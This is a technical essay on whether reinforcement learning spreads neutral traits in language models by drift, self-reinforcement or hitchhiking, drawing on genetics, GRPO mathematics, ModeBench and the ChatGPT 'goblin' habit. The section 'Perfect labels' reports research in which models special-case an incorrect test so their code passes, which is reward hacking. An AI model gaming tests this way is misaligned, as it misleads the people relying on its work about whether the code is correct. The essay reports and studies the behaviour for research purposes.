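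For a yes-or-no choice, the natural gradient divides the ordinary gradient for z, which is y − p, by the Fisher information. This measures how sensitive the distribution is to z and here equals p(1−p), so it cancels the factor that converts a change in z into a change in p:

ordinary gradient: change in p ≈ αA p(1−p)(y − p)

natural gradient: change in p ≈ αA (y − p)

If A is 1 for selected samples and 0 for the rest, averaging the natural-gradient update over the selected samples gives PBIL with ρ = α. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) derives both PBIL and the compact genetic algorithm as natural-gradient ascent on the probabilities of independent yes-or-no variables. *Sample Reuse via Importance Sampling in Information Geometric Optimization* (2018) writes out the weights, which for the compact genetic algorithm's two samples are 0.5 on the better and −0.5 on the worse.

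*Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2012) describes the quantity that the algorithm increases in this framework as an adaptive transform of the original score. GRPO's advantages adapt similarly, since the same reward counts for more in a group that mostly fails. Akimoto and Ollivier prove that any step size up to 1 steadily improves the objective, measured by its quantiles. But this improvement doesn't limit drift, because PBIL's N_e is smallest at a step size of 1.

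Ordinary GRPO uses the ordinary gradient, which lacks this cancellation, and the difference matters most for rare behaviours. At p = 1%, a given rollout changes p by only about a hundredth as much as it would under the natural gradient. The expected change in p is exactly zero in PBIL, but the ordinary update pulls p slightly towards one half on average, as in the group of four. Both this pull and the variance from drift shrink with the square of the learning rate, so lowering the learning rate doesn't make the pull negligible compared with the variance. PBIL's fixation times therefore don't carry over automatically.

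### What the theorems assume

Doerr and Zheng call a bit neutral only if changing it never affects the score, whatever the other bits are. A remark that helps on some prompts and does equal harm on others wouldn't qualify, even though its average effect is zero. They extend only the lower bounds to bits that sometimes affect the score. If a 1 never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, the probability of a 1 still takes a time of at least order μ/ρ², on average, to fall from 1/2 to 1/4, because selection in favour of the 1 can't make that fall happen sooner.

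The theorems also assume that each bit has its own probability and that the algorithm samples it independently of the others. A neutral bit can benefit once from appearing in a good string, but the next round of sampling breaks up the combination, as complete recombination would. A language model conditions each token on the earlier ones, and all its behaviours share the same weights. Both can preserve an association between a remark and whatever earned the reward, which the theorems rule out by assuming independence.

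The algorithms in the proofs have no lower limit on the probabilities. Many practical versions keep every probability between 1/D and 1 − 1/D, where D is the length of the string, so that both values of each bit can still be sampled. The bounds on timing then apply to how long a probability takes to reach one of these limits, and it can later move away again. The proof for the compact genetic algorithm also assumes that its probabilities are always whole multiples of 1/K.

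Finally, PBIL always selects μ strings, even when every string has the same score. It breaks ties at random and moves towards the selected strings, so a neutral bit keeps drifting after the problem is solved. Under GRPO, fewer groups produce an update as the model masters a prompt, so N_e for that prompt grows without limit. Drift from that prompt can therefore stop while several equally good answers remain.

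## The view that the commoner variant reinforces itself

On the drift account, two equally rewarded variants are neutral, so only sampling noise changes their relative frequency. A rival account is that the more common variant has an advantage, because the model produces it more often and training therefore strengthens it more often, which makes it even more common.

Both accounts predict that one variant eventually takes over. Under genetic drift, a variant that starts at 40% takes over in 40% of training runs. Under self-reinforcement, the variant that starts out more common takes over in nearly all runs, and chance determines the outcome only when the variants start at nearly equal frequencies.

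### Two correct answers in one softmax

Suppose every possible answer to a prompt has its own logit. Answers 1 and 2 are both correct and have probabilities p₁ and p₂. When the model samples an answer with advantage A, the policy gradient adds αA to the sampled answer's logit. It also subtracts αAp from the logit of every answer, including the sampled one, where p is that answer's probability.

Over many samples the subtractions cancel, because GRPO's advantages average zero. The additions don't. The model samples answer 1 a fraction p₁ of the time, and each time the answer earns the advantage of a correct answer, A₊. Its logit therefore rises by αA₊p₁ on average, while the logit of answer 2 rises by αA₊p₂. The log of the ratio p₁/p₂ is the difference between the two logits, so

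E[Δ log(p₁/p₂)] = αA₊(p₁ − p₂)

This is Theorem 4.3 of *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, except that the theorem sums the rollouts' contributions instead of averaging them, which multiplies the result by the number of rollouts.

The model in the earlier example gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. In a large GRPO group A₊ is 0.5, so the two correct logits rise by 0.3α and 0.1α, and the log of their probability ratio rises by 0.2α. The ratio would stay at three to one only if both logits rose by the same amount.

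The natural gradient removes the factor p from each answer's expected update, so both logits rise by αA₊ and the ratio of the answers' probabilities stays the same. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found no systematic advantage under GRPO because their equations have this natural-gradient form. *Rate or Fate?* also notes in a footnote that with a natural gradient, only sampling noise would change the shares of the correct answers. A policy that always gives one correct answer gets the same reward as a policy that alternates between two, so the bias toward the more common answer comes entirely from how the ordinary gradient converts rewards into changes in logits.

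*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* states its theorem a little too strongly. It assumes that answer 1 is ahead at the start and concludes that the expected change favours answer 1 at every later step. But the expected change favours whichever answer is currently ahead, so it favours answer 2 if noise puts answer 2 in front. The paper also likens the process to a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. In the classic version, the expected share of each colour never changes, so the urn models drift better than self-reinforcement.

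### Winner takes all

*Rate or Fate?* follows the process to its end, without noise. Let y_j be answer j's share of the correct answers. Then

dy_j/dt = κ y_j (y_j − Σ y_k²)

where the sum runs over all the correct answers and κ is positive as long as the grader is better than chance. An answer gains whenever its share exceeds the sum of the squared shares. With shares of 40%, 38% and 22%, that sum is 0.353, so the first two answers both gain at first, at the expense of the third. Later the sum rises above the second answer's share, and it declines too. The order of the answers never changes, so the initial favourite ends up with everything.

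Training has the opposite effect on wrong answers. It lowers the probability of the most common wrong answer most often, so the probabilities of the wrong answers become more equal as they fall.

For two correct answers, the right-hand side simplifies to κy(1−y)(2y−1). Population geneticists use the same expression for genes where individuals with two different variants are less fit than those with two copies of the same variant. There too, the rarer variant declines, even though neither variant is better in itself.

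The speed κ depends on the probability b that the model gives a wrong answer. Under GRPO, κ is proportional to √(b(1−b)), so it goes to zero as the errors disappear. The same equations describe the decline in errors, so they also give how much concentration comes with a given improvement. The table shows this for two correct answers and one wrong one, with an initial error rate of 20%.

| Favourite's initial share of correct answers | Share when errors reach 1% | Share when errors reach 0.1% |
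|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 97% |
| 60% | 75% | 87% |
| 51% | 53% | 56% |

The learning rate and the group size don't affect these figures. A lower learning rate equally slows the removal of errors and the concentration on the more common variant. But it slows drift even more, so self-reinforcement should matter more than noise at low learning rates.

Chance can still decide which of two correct answers prevails if they start almost equally likely. With a learning rate of 0.1, groups of 16 and 80% accuracy, a standard approximation gives the more common answer at least an 84% chance of staying ahead if it starts with 51.4% of the probability on correct answers. If it starts with 55%, the chance is above 99.9%, compared with 55% under pure drift.

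### One remark, two parameterisations

These results concern whole answers that each have their own logit. They don't necessarily apply to the remark about the grader, a trait that many different answers can share. Suppose the remark appears with probability p, the answer is correct with probability q, and the two are independent. If the remark has its own logit, the expected change in that logit is zero by the covariance formula.

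Now suppose the model has one logit for each of the four combinations of remark and correctness. The expected change in each logit is α times the combination's probability times its advantage. With p = 0.25, q = 0.75 and α = 1, GRPO in a large group gives:

| Combination | Probability | Advantage | Expected change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark, correct | 18.75% | +0.577 | +0.108 |
| No remark, correct | 56.25% | +0.577 | +0.325 |
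| Remark, wrong | 6.25% | −1.732 | −0.108 |
| No remark, wrong | 18.75% | −1.732 | −0.325 |

The log-odds of the remark fall by 0.217 among correct answers and rise by the same amount among wrong answers. Correct answers are three times as common, so the remark's overall frequency falls by about 0.02.

The general formula takes only a few steps. Write c for q(1−q) times the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers. The four logits then change by αcp, αc(1−p), −αcp and −αc(1−p), in the order of the table. The log-odds of the remark change by αc(2p−1) among correct answers and by the same amount with the opposite sign among wrong ones. Multiplying by p(1−p) converts log-odds into frequency, and weighting the two groups by q and 1−q gives

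E[Δp] ≈ αc(2q−1) p(1−p)(2p−1)

Training may also change the proportion of correct answers, but this doesn't affect p at first, because the remark is equally common among correct and incorrect answers. The majority form therefore becomes more common when accuracy is above 50%, becomes less common when it is below 50%, and stays at the same frequency when it is 50%. At 25% accuracy, the frequency of the remark in the example would rise by about 0.02 instead of falling by that amount.

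The formula holds only for the first step. After one update, the remark is rarer among correct answers than among wrong ones, so it is no longer independent of correctness. As accuracy approaches 100%, the remark's overall frequency approaches its frequency among correct answers, where the majority form gains at every level of accuracy. A model that starts at 25% accuracy could therefore make the remark more often early in training and less often later.

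The two versions of the model have the same probabilities and rewards, and differ only in which adjustable numbers produce the probabilities. Yet the remark is neutral in one version and not in the other, so we can't tell from rewards alone whether an equally rewarded remark is neutral.

A language model chooses one token at a time from a softmax that depends on the text so far. If every continuation at some point leads to the same average reward, the expected change in every logit at that point is zero. Self-reinforcement therefore requires a worse option in the same softmax. A choice between two sound methods and a third that often fails meets this condition. An optional remark after the algebra is finished probably doesn't, unless some of the other things the model might write there would make the answer wrong. This suggests that self-reinforcement better explains how a model settles on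 one method of solving a problem than how it picks up a verbal habit. The reasoning is only a guide, though, because a real model computes all these logits from shared weights.

### Must one answer win?

In Theorem C.1, Dang and colleagues go beyond expected changes and conclude that one of several equally good options is certain to take over. They attribute this to updates that reinforce themselves once chance has favoured one option.

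A rough argument for the case of two correct answers leads to the same conclusion. Sampling noise soon breaks any tie, and the expected change then favours the more common answer. As that answer's share approaches 100%, nearly every correct rollout contains it, so the noise in the log-ratio becomes negligible compared with the push in its favour. The error rate approaches zero without reaching it, and each tenfold reduction in errors adds a similar amount to the more common answer's log-odds, so the total push has no limit.

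A proof that collapse is certain must also rule out large reversals, so a large average gain for the leader isn't enough. Suppose the log-ratio is equally likely to rise or fall by 2. The leader's odds then grow by a factor of 3.8 on average, but so do the odds against it, because large increases dominate an average of exponentials. A lower bound on the average odds for the leader therefore doesn't give an upper bound on the average odds against it.

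Even when the model is certain to collapse onto one variant eventually, the collapse can be too slow to matter. In the table above, a variant that starts with 60% of the correct answers still has only 87% when the model is wrong once in a thousand attempts. We can also be certain that one variant will win without knowing which.

### Does the initial favourite win?

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* reports a toy experiment in which GRPO settled on one of three equally probable correct tokens. The experiment also included starts where the correct tokens had unequal probabilities. The researchers trained a softmax over 20 tokens for 300 updates from three starting points, with five random seeds each.

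| Starting ratio of the correct tokens | Initial share of the first token | Runs won by each token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 33% | 3, 1, 1 |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 41% | 5, 0, 0 |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 57% | 5, 0, 0 |

When the correct tokens started with equal probabilities, the winner was arbitrary, as both accounts predict. When they started with unequal probabilities, the initially most likely token won all ten runs. Under drift, each token's chance of winning would equal its initial share, and ten wins out of ten would occur about once in 1,500 tries. A larger initial lead also produced a more complete collapse by the end of training. Entropy, which measures how evenly the correct tokens share the probability, ended at 16% of its maximum after the most uneven start and 32% after the milder one.

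In this setting, self-reinforcement describes the outcome better than pure drift does. But the experiment gives every token its own logit, as the theory assumes, so it tests the mathematics without showing whether language models behave this way.

The paper's experiments on language models instead test a remedy, UCPO, which moves some of the credit that GRPO gives to correct responses towards the less probable ones. In three models, UCPO raised the average chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO. Correct solutions to the same problem also shared fewer equations. Boosting rarer correct responses evidently preserves variety, but that doesn't establish that self-reinforcement had been removing it. The experiments used a setting where 80% of the credit still follows current frequencies and 20% is shared equally among the correct answers. In a model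 with separate logits, the equal part wouldn't change the ratio between two correct answers, so UCPO would slow self-reinforcement by a fifth without reversing it.

### ModeBench

The fullest measurements in language models come from *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026). RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. The paper introduces ModeBench, a collection of problems that each have several valid solutions. A program determines whether each response is correct and which solution it represents, so rewording a solution doesn't count as finding a new one.

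The researchers used five kinds of problem: colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing a short Python function that returns divisors, choosing steps for solving an equation, and picking ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional targets. For each kind, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 384 problems and tested it on 128 others. They went through the training problems eight times, with 16 rollouts per problem each time. They repeated this with five seeds for each of three methods: GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which gives extra weight to rare successes.

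Their measure of diversity is

1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct responses that represent solution c. It is the probability that two correct responses to the same problem represent different solutions. Geneticists measure neutral diversity in the same way and call it expected heterozygosity. For two variants it equals 2p(1−p). It is also one minus the sum of squares in the winner-takes-all equation, so a correct answer gains there when its share exceeds one minus the heterozygosity.

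Diversity was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem type. The drop was sharpest for the Python problems. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with Dr. GRPO it did so for as few as 22. In a separate check on the graph and snack problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new responses per problem from models of three sizes trained with Dr. GRPO. Diversity had fallen in all 30 training runs.

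The paper attributes the loss to self-reinforcement, but drift also reduces heterozygosity. Self-reinforcement from a common starting point should lead runs with different seeds to the same solution more consistently than drift would, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The closest evidence is a set of 20 runs on the Python problems with a smaller model, most of them with altered training settings. Nineteen solved about 17% of the test problems within eight attempts, and one solved them all. The similar scores suggest that the nineteen runs arrived at the same program or equivalent ones, as self-reinforcement would predict. But those programs solved fewer problems than the twentieth run's program, so they weren't neutral alternatives to it. Rewards were also scarce, since only 1.5% of groups in the standard runs contained both right and wrong answers, and the other groups produced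 no update.

The researchers have released their trained models sorted by seed, so this view can be tested directly. For each problem, one could find the untrained model's most common correct solution and count how often it is still the most common after training. Problems where that solution starts with 55 or 60% of the correct responses would be especially informative, because drift predicts that it will often lose its lead, while self-reinforcement predicts that it rarely will.

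Changing the training settings gives only weak evidence for distinguishing self-reinforcement from drift. Bigger groups should slow drift but not self-reinforcement. With the smallest model, increasing the group size from 16 to 24 rollouts changed the average diversity from 0.004 to 0.008, a negligible difference. But diversity was so close to zero in both cases that a moderate slowing of drift would have been hard to see.

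The learning rate results are slightly more informative. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value on the graph problems, the share solved within eight attempts rose from 33% to 43%, and diversity rose from almost zero to 0.062. If self-reinforcement were acting alone, diversity would depend only on how far errors had fallen, so a run that solved more problems should not have kept more variety. Noise would explain the result better, because a lower learning rate reduces noise more than it reduces learning. But more varied responses also make a model more likely to solve a problem within eight attempts, so the higher success rate may not mean that fewer individual responses were wrong.

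### Competition within and between problems

The equations for self-reinforcement describe a loop on a single prompt, in which the model samples an answer, training strengthens it, and the model samples it again. ModeBench measures diversity on problems that were never part of training, so the loop can't have run on them. Even on the training problems it ran only eight times, and in the language-model experiments in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* only twice. If self-reinforcement caused the loss of diversity, it must have acted on habits that carry over from one problem to the next, such as trying the lowest-numbered colour first.

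One of the remedies that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested supports this. They stored correct solutions that the model had found during training and later trained it on them again. When they kept only the first solution found for each problem, diversity averaged 0.218 across the five kinds of problem, compared with 0.004 without the extra training. If solutions competed only with other solutions to the same problem, extra training on one should have made the rest rarer and reduced diversity. Storing up to 16 solutions per problem and training on them equally raised diversity further, to 0.372.

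More than half of the benefit thus came from practising a single solution to each problem, most likely because the stored solutions differed from problem to problem, which kept one habit from spreading to all of them. A habit that does spread across problems may not be neutral, even if it is only one of several correct approaches to each. An approach that works on 300 of the 384 training problems earns more reward than one that works on 100, so ordinary selection would favour it even if it was rare at first.

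## The view that incidental computations ride along with rewarded ones

A remark with no effect on reward may still become more common because it is connected to something that training rewards, which would be the counterpart of genetic hitchhiking. The connection could be shared credit, where the remark and a useful step occur in the same rollout and receive the same advantage. It could also be shared parameters, where the remark and the step depend on some of the same weights, so strengthening the step changes the probability of the remark even on prompts where the step never occurs.

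Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) set out this view in detail in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward function doesn't target it but training makes it more or less common by shifting probability between responses. This broad definition covers both neutral remarks that spread by chance and untargeted habits that help the model earn reward.

### Shared credit

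The standard update gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *ARCA* (2026) proposes weighting the tokens unequally. *R³L* (2026) points out that when a rollout fails because of one mistake at the last step, a uniform advantage lowers the probability of all the correct reasoning before it.

By the covariance formula, a useless remark's own tokens are on average neither reinforced nor discouraged, however good or bad the preceding text was. This holds even when all tokens get equal credit and the remark often accompanies success.

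The remark can still become more common as the text that leads to it does, but only up to a limit. In the earlier example, the model writes "this is easy" after 40% of its correct derivations, so better derivations can't make the remark appear in more than 40% of rollouts.

A trait can hitchhike to fixation only if it is inseparable from what earns the reward. Soubki and colleagues built a toy model that meets this condition. Each of 512 prompts has 16 possible responses with separate logits, and each response has a fixed quality, which determines its chance of reward, and a trait that does not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when the researchers made it more common among high-quality responses and declined when they made it more common among low-quality ones. The toy model samples whole responses, so a trait can never leave the response it started in, as in microbes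 that reproduce without recombination. A language model, however, writes one token at a time and can put the same remark after a good derivation or a bad one.

### Shared parameters

Let g_i be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i, which is the direction in weight space that makes the rollout more probable. Let P(b) be the probability of some behaviour b, possibly on a different prompt, and let g_b be the gradient of log P(b). An update on B rollouts changes the weights by

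Δθ = (α/B) Σ_i A_i g_i

To first order, any small change in the weights changes log P(b) by the inner product g_b · Δθ, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Substituting the update gives

Δ log P(b) ≈ (α/B) Σ_i A_i (g_i · g_b)

Reinforcing rollout i can change the probability of b even if the rollout doesn't contain b. It makes b more probable if the inner product of g_i and g_b is positive, and less probable if it is negative. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) proves a token-by-token version of this formula, with an error proportional to α². *TraPO* (2025) applies the same reasoning to how a GRPO update on one question affects the responses to another. Training usually uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight, so in practice the inner products need the same rescaling.

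A model with three weights, u, v and w, is enough to show the effect. It chooses whether to use a sound method, with log-odds u + w, and independently whether to make the remark, with log-odds v + w. The answer is correct exactly when the model uses the method. At the start, the model uses the method half the time and makes the remark 20% of the time.

In a large GRPO group, rollouts with the method have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The choice of method therefore raises u and w by 0.5α each, on average. The choice of whether to make the remark has no average effect on v or w, because the remark is uncorrelated with reward. But the log-odds of the remark are v + w, so the 0.5α increase in w makes the remark more probable.

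Taking inner products of the gradients gives the same result. With the weights in the order u, v, w, the gradient of the method's log-odds is (1, 0, 1) and the gradient of the remark's is (0, 1, 1). The inner product of the method's gradient with itself is 2, and with the remark's gradient it is 1, so the remark's log-odds rise half as much as the method's. The table shows how often the remark appears after training has raised the use of the method from 50% to 99%, for different ways the remark can depend on the shared weight.

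| Log-odds of the remark | Initial frequency | Frequency when the method reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| v (no shared weight) | 20% | 20% |
| v + 0.1w | 20% | 24% |
| v + w | 20% | 71% |
| v − w | 20% | 2.5% |

These figures leave out sampling noise. The proof that a neutral remark has no expected change assumed that the remark had its own parameter, as in the first row. In the other rows, the remark is still neutral because it doesn't affect reward, but its expected change is not zero.

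### Fresh rollouts as recombination

Recombination separates a neutral variant from the favourable mutation beside it, and fresh rollouts do something similar in training. Suppose the remark appears in the only correct rollout of a group and gains probability from it. In the next batch, the model samples both the remark and the derivation again. Some rollouts then contain the remark but fail, and others succeed without it, so the accidental association is gone.

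This association disappears faster than any in genetics, where even genes on different chromosomes keep half of theirs from one generation to the next. A remark with its own log-odds keeps none of its association after one batch, but it keeps the probability it has gained because nothing lowers it again. Accidental shared credit is therefore the source of the noise that the drift account describes.

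Some training methods deliberately limit which text gets credit. *R³L* compares a failed attempt with a retry that differs only after a chosen turn. The text before that turn is identical in both, so it can't explain why one succeeded, and the method leaves it out of the update. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does the same with groups of rollouts that continue from a shared prefix, but it also uses ordinary rollouts in which credit covers the whole response. A remark in the shared text gets no credit from these comparisons, much as a crossover close to a favourable mutation limits how much of the chromosome spreads with it.

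Training prompts can also separate features that usually occur together. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive text when a prompt had a target feature and negative text otherwise. In one task the target was a film rating above six out of ten. The word "review", an irrelevant feature, accompanied the target in training, so the model could get full reward by relying on either. Adding prompts that had the irrelevant feature but not the target taught the model to handle such prompts correctly. These prompts had to make up 5% of the training data in the rating task, 1% in a task based on the choice between "film" and "movie", and 50% in a task based on counting spaces. The harder the target was for the model to detect, the more such prompts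 it needed.

In the three-weight model, fresh rollouts can't separate the remark from the method. They correctly show that the remark doesn't affect success, so training doesn't push v up or down on average. But every rollout that succeeds because of the method raises w, which is also part of the remark's log-odds.

Geneticists call the corresponding situation pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. According to *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, this can happen because a gene's product has several targets or because it belongs to a metabolic pathway with several effects further down. For two traits that each depend on a single gene, *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* gives the genetic correlation in a backcross (hybrids bred with one of the parent strains) as ±(1 − 2r), where r is the rate of recombination between the genes. The correlation is zero for unlinked genes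 (r = 0.5) and ±0.8 when r = 0.1. With pleiotropy r is zero, so the correlation is ±1. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* explains that further generations of recombination can weaken a correlation due to linkage, but one due to pleiotropy persists.

Shared credit thus more closely resembles hitchhiking with very frequent recombination, while shared parameters more closely resemble pleiotropy. Birky and Walsh's result that linkage doesn't change the long-run rate at which neutral mutations become fixed has no equivalent for shared parameters, because the expected change there isn't zero.

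Biologists can measure the effects of linkage and pleiotropy separately. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* analysed 500 model populations of 1,000 individuals by shuffling gene variants among individuals. Shuffling destroys linkage, so any remaining covariance between traits is due to pleiotropy. In asexual populations that had evolved in correlated environments, most of the covariance remained.

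A similar test on a language model would take little compute. One could compute an ordinary update, then compute it again without counting the remark's own tokens. The second update gives the remark no credit of its own, so any change in the remark's probability at a given point in the text must come through shared weights.

### The effect of bigger batches

A bigger batch makes accidental associations smaller, because the remark's share of the successes gets closer to its share of the failures. If the remark has its own log-odds and a frequency of 20%, chance typically moves the log-odds by 0.4α/√B in one update. The push from the shared weight doesn't depend on B:

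| Rollouts per update | Typical chance movement, remark with its own weight | Average movement, remark with log-odds v + w |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.071α | 0.5α |
| 512 | 0.018α | 0.5α |
| 8,192 | 0.0044α | 0.5α |

With shared parameters, a bigger batch only makes the rise in the remark more predictable.

Genetic draft also persists in large populations, because each favourable mutation arises on only one chromosome, however many chromosomes there are. In training, shared credit averages out in large batches even when successes are rare. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 512 usually contains at most one success, and whatever else is in that rollout gets the credit too. A batch of 51,200 contains about 51 successes, and about ten of them include the remark, close to its usual 20%. A bigger batch will also contain more rare solutions, much as a larger population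 has more sweeps, but each solution will appear in a wider variety of rollouts.

The effect of shared parameters resembles draft only in that it doesn't depend much on sample size, which is the number of rollouts in training and the population size in genetics. Draft spreads a neutral variant in some populations and eliminates it in others, leaving its average frequency across populations unchanged, whereas a shared weight pushes in the same direction in every run that starts from the same model. Whether the remark depends on v + w or v − w may be an accident of pretraining, but a developer normally has only one pretrained model, and repeating the reinforcement learning with more rollouts or a new random seed doesn't change the sign that model started with.

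### The goblins

The use of "goblin" by OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a verbal habit spreading beyond where training rewarded it. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Later, the optional Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

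The developers compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for those with either word in 76.2% of the datasets examined. So the goblins were not neutral in the Nerdy condition, and ordinary selection can explain their increase there.

It is unclear exactly what the reward favoured. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. But a grader that favoured playful writing in general would produce the same comparison if playful answers mentioned more goblins, and the goblins would then have been hitchhiking on the playfulness. Regrading the same answers with "goblin" replaced by a duller noun would distinguish the two explanations.

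Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion outside the Nerdy condition, where that reward didn't apply. Shared parameters can explain this. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's log-odds multiplies its frequency by a roughly fixed factor. An increase of 0.7, for example, roughly doubles both a rate of 1 in 100 and a rate of 1 in 10,000. The similar proportional increases therefore suggest that training raised the word's log-odds by nearly the same amount with and without the Nerdy prompt.

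Tomihari's analysis includes a mechanism that would do this. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the feature vector φ, and the final layer has a row of weights for each token. The token's logit is the inner product of its row with φ. When a sampled token has advantage A and probability π, the update adds αA(1 − π)φ to its row. In a different context with features φ′, this raises the token's logit by

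αA(1 − π)(φ · φ′)

If the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, the token gains 60% as much in the new context as in the one where it earned the reward. Tomihari measured average similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 in two small open models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Random vectors with as many dimensions would have similarities within a few hundredths of zero. As long as the inner products aren't negative, this part of a rewarding update favours the sampled token more than any other in any context.

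The final layer connects a word to the same word elsewhere, but it doesn't connect a remark to the different words that make up a useful method. It therefore better explains how a rewarded habit spreads to new contexts than how an unrewarded one starts. For an unrewarded habit to start this way, the remark and the method would have to be connected through the earlier layers.

The goblin habit also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate text. OpenAI reused model-written rollouts as training examples and found many goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Here rollouts do leave descendants, because a later model learns from copies of them. But the goblins aren't an example of a neutral habit spreading on its own, because they were rewarded in one condition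 and carried over to the others through shared parameters, and imitation then made them more common.

### Perfect labels

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues came closer to reinforcing a computation that did not contribute to approval. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test was wrong. A model could pass that test only by writing code that treated its input as a special case, which they counted as a hack.

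The researchers first generated solutions with a prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. The model hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked them with a language model and by hand. This left 146 examples. They removed the encouragement to hack from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on these examples.

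The trained model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, although it had seen no hacks in training. When the researchers instead left the encouragement in the training prompt, the hack rate fell. The reasoning in the training examples probably caused the increase. The model that wrote them mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered a workaround for the incorrect test and then wrote the correct function.

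Alex Turner, who suggested the project, takes the result as support for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. On this reading the thoughts about hacking got credit because they were in the same text as an honest answer. But nothing in the experiment made such thoughts more likely to pass the filter, and the training differed from reinforcement learning in a way that accounts for the increase. The examples came from one prompt and the model trained on them under another. If a thought appears in a share p₁ of the examples and the model would write it with probability p₂ under the plain prompt, imitation pushes its log-odds by

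α(p₁ − p₂)

This is positive whenever the encouraging prompt made the thought more common. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model trains under the prompt that produced the rollouts, so p₁ equals p₂ on average and the push disappears. In genetic terms, the thoughts migrated from a population where they were already common, so they could spread without being rewarded or hitchhiking on anything that was.

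The increase in hacking itself requires some connection between reasoning and actions, because every training example ended with an honest answer. One commenter suggests that the model tends to make its answers consistent with its reasoning, so more talk of special cases leads to more special cases. Shared weights could also connect reasoning and actions directly. Training on the same answers with the reasoning removed would help distinguish these explanations, and Azarbal agrees that the test would be valuable.

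The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot before training. In every model, though, removing the encouragement from the training prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in. The honest answers seem to have reduced hacking while the reasoning increased it, and the net effect depended on how much the model hacked to begin with. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today.

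Another commenter questions whether reinforcing a line of reasoning reinforces the computation behind it. The gradient points towards the easiest way to make the same tokens more probable, which may not be the computation that produced them. The inner-product formula is consistent with this, since it contains the gradient of the text's probability but nothing about what caused the text. A hidden computation gets stronger only if strengthening it would make the rewarded text more likely.

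### Hints and internal features

Soubki and colleagues looked for hitchhiking in two small language models. They trained the first, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on four-option arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. Afterwards they measured how much the model's answers changed when they replaced one wrong suggestion with another.

| How often the suggestion was right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
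|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The reward wasn't defined in terms of the suggestions, so this counts as hitchhiking by the researchers' definition. But a model that guesses is right 25% of the time, and one that copies suggestions with 75% accuracy is right 75% of the time, so copying earned more reward than guessing in the runs where it spread. When the suggestions were 25% accurate, copying earned the same reward as guessing, and the habit didn't take hold. That condition doesn't test neutrality either, because a model that can do the sums loses reward by copying, and a model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly.

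In the second experiment, the researchers tracked features, which are patterns of internal activity, in Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 training updates on maths problems. They scored each feature on a response by its highest activation anywhere in the text. They chose five features that initially correlated with correct answers, five that correlated with wrong ones and five with correlations near zero. The features associated with correct answers generally rose and those associated with wrong answers fell, while the neutral ones stayed fairly close to their starting values.

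In a version where training could adjust every layer, the researchers checked the first three updates with fresh samples. In the first run, changes in the model's text lowered all five neutral features by 0.01 to 0.14, and each 95% interval excluded zero. The features associated with wrong answers fell by 0.39 to 0.83. Drift would have moved some neutral features up and others down, so a common cause is more likely. If responses got shorter, for instance, every feature would have fewer places to reach a high activation.

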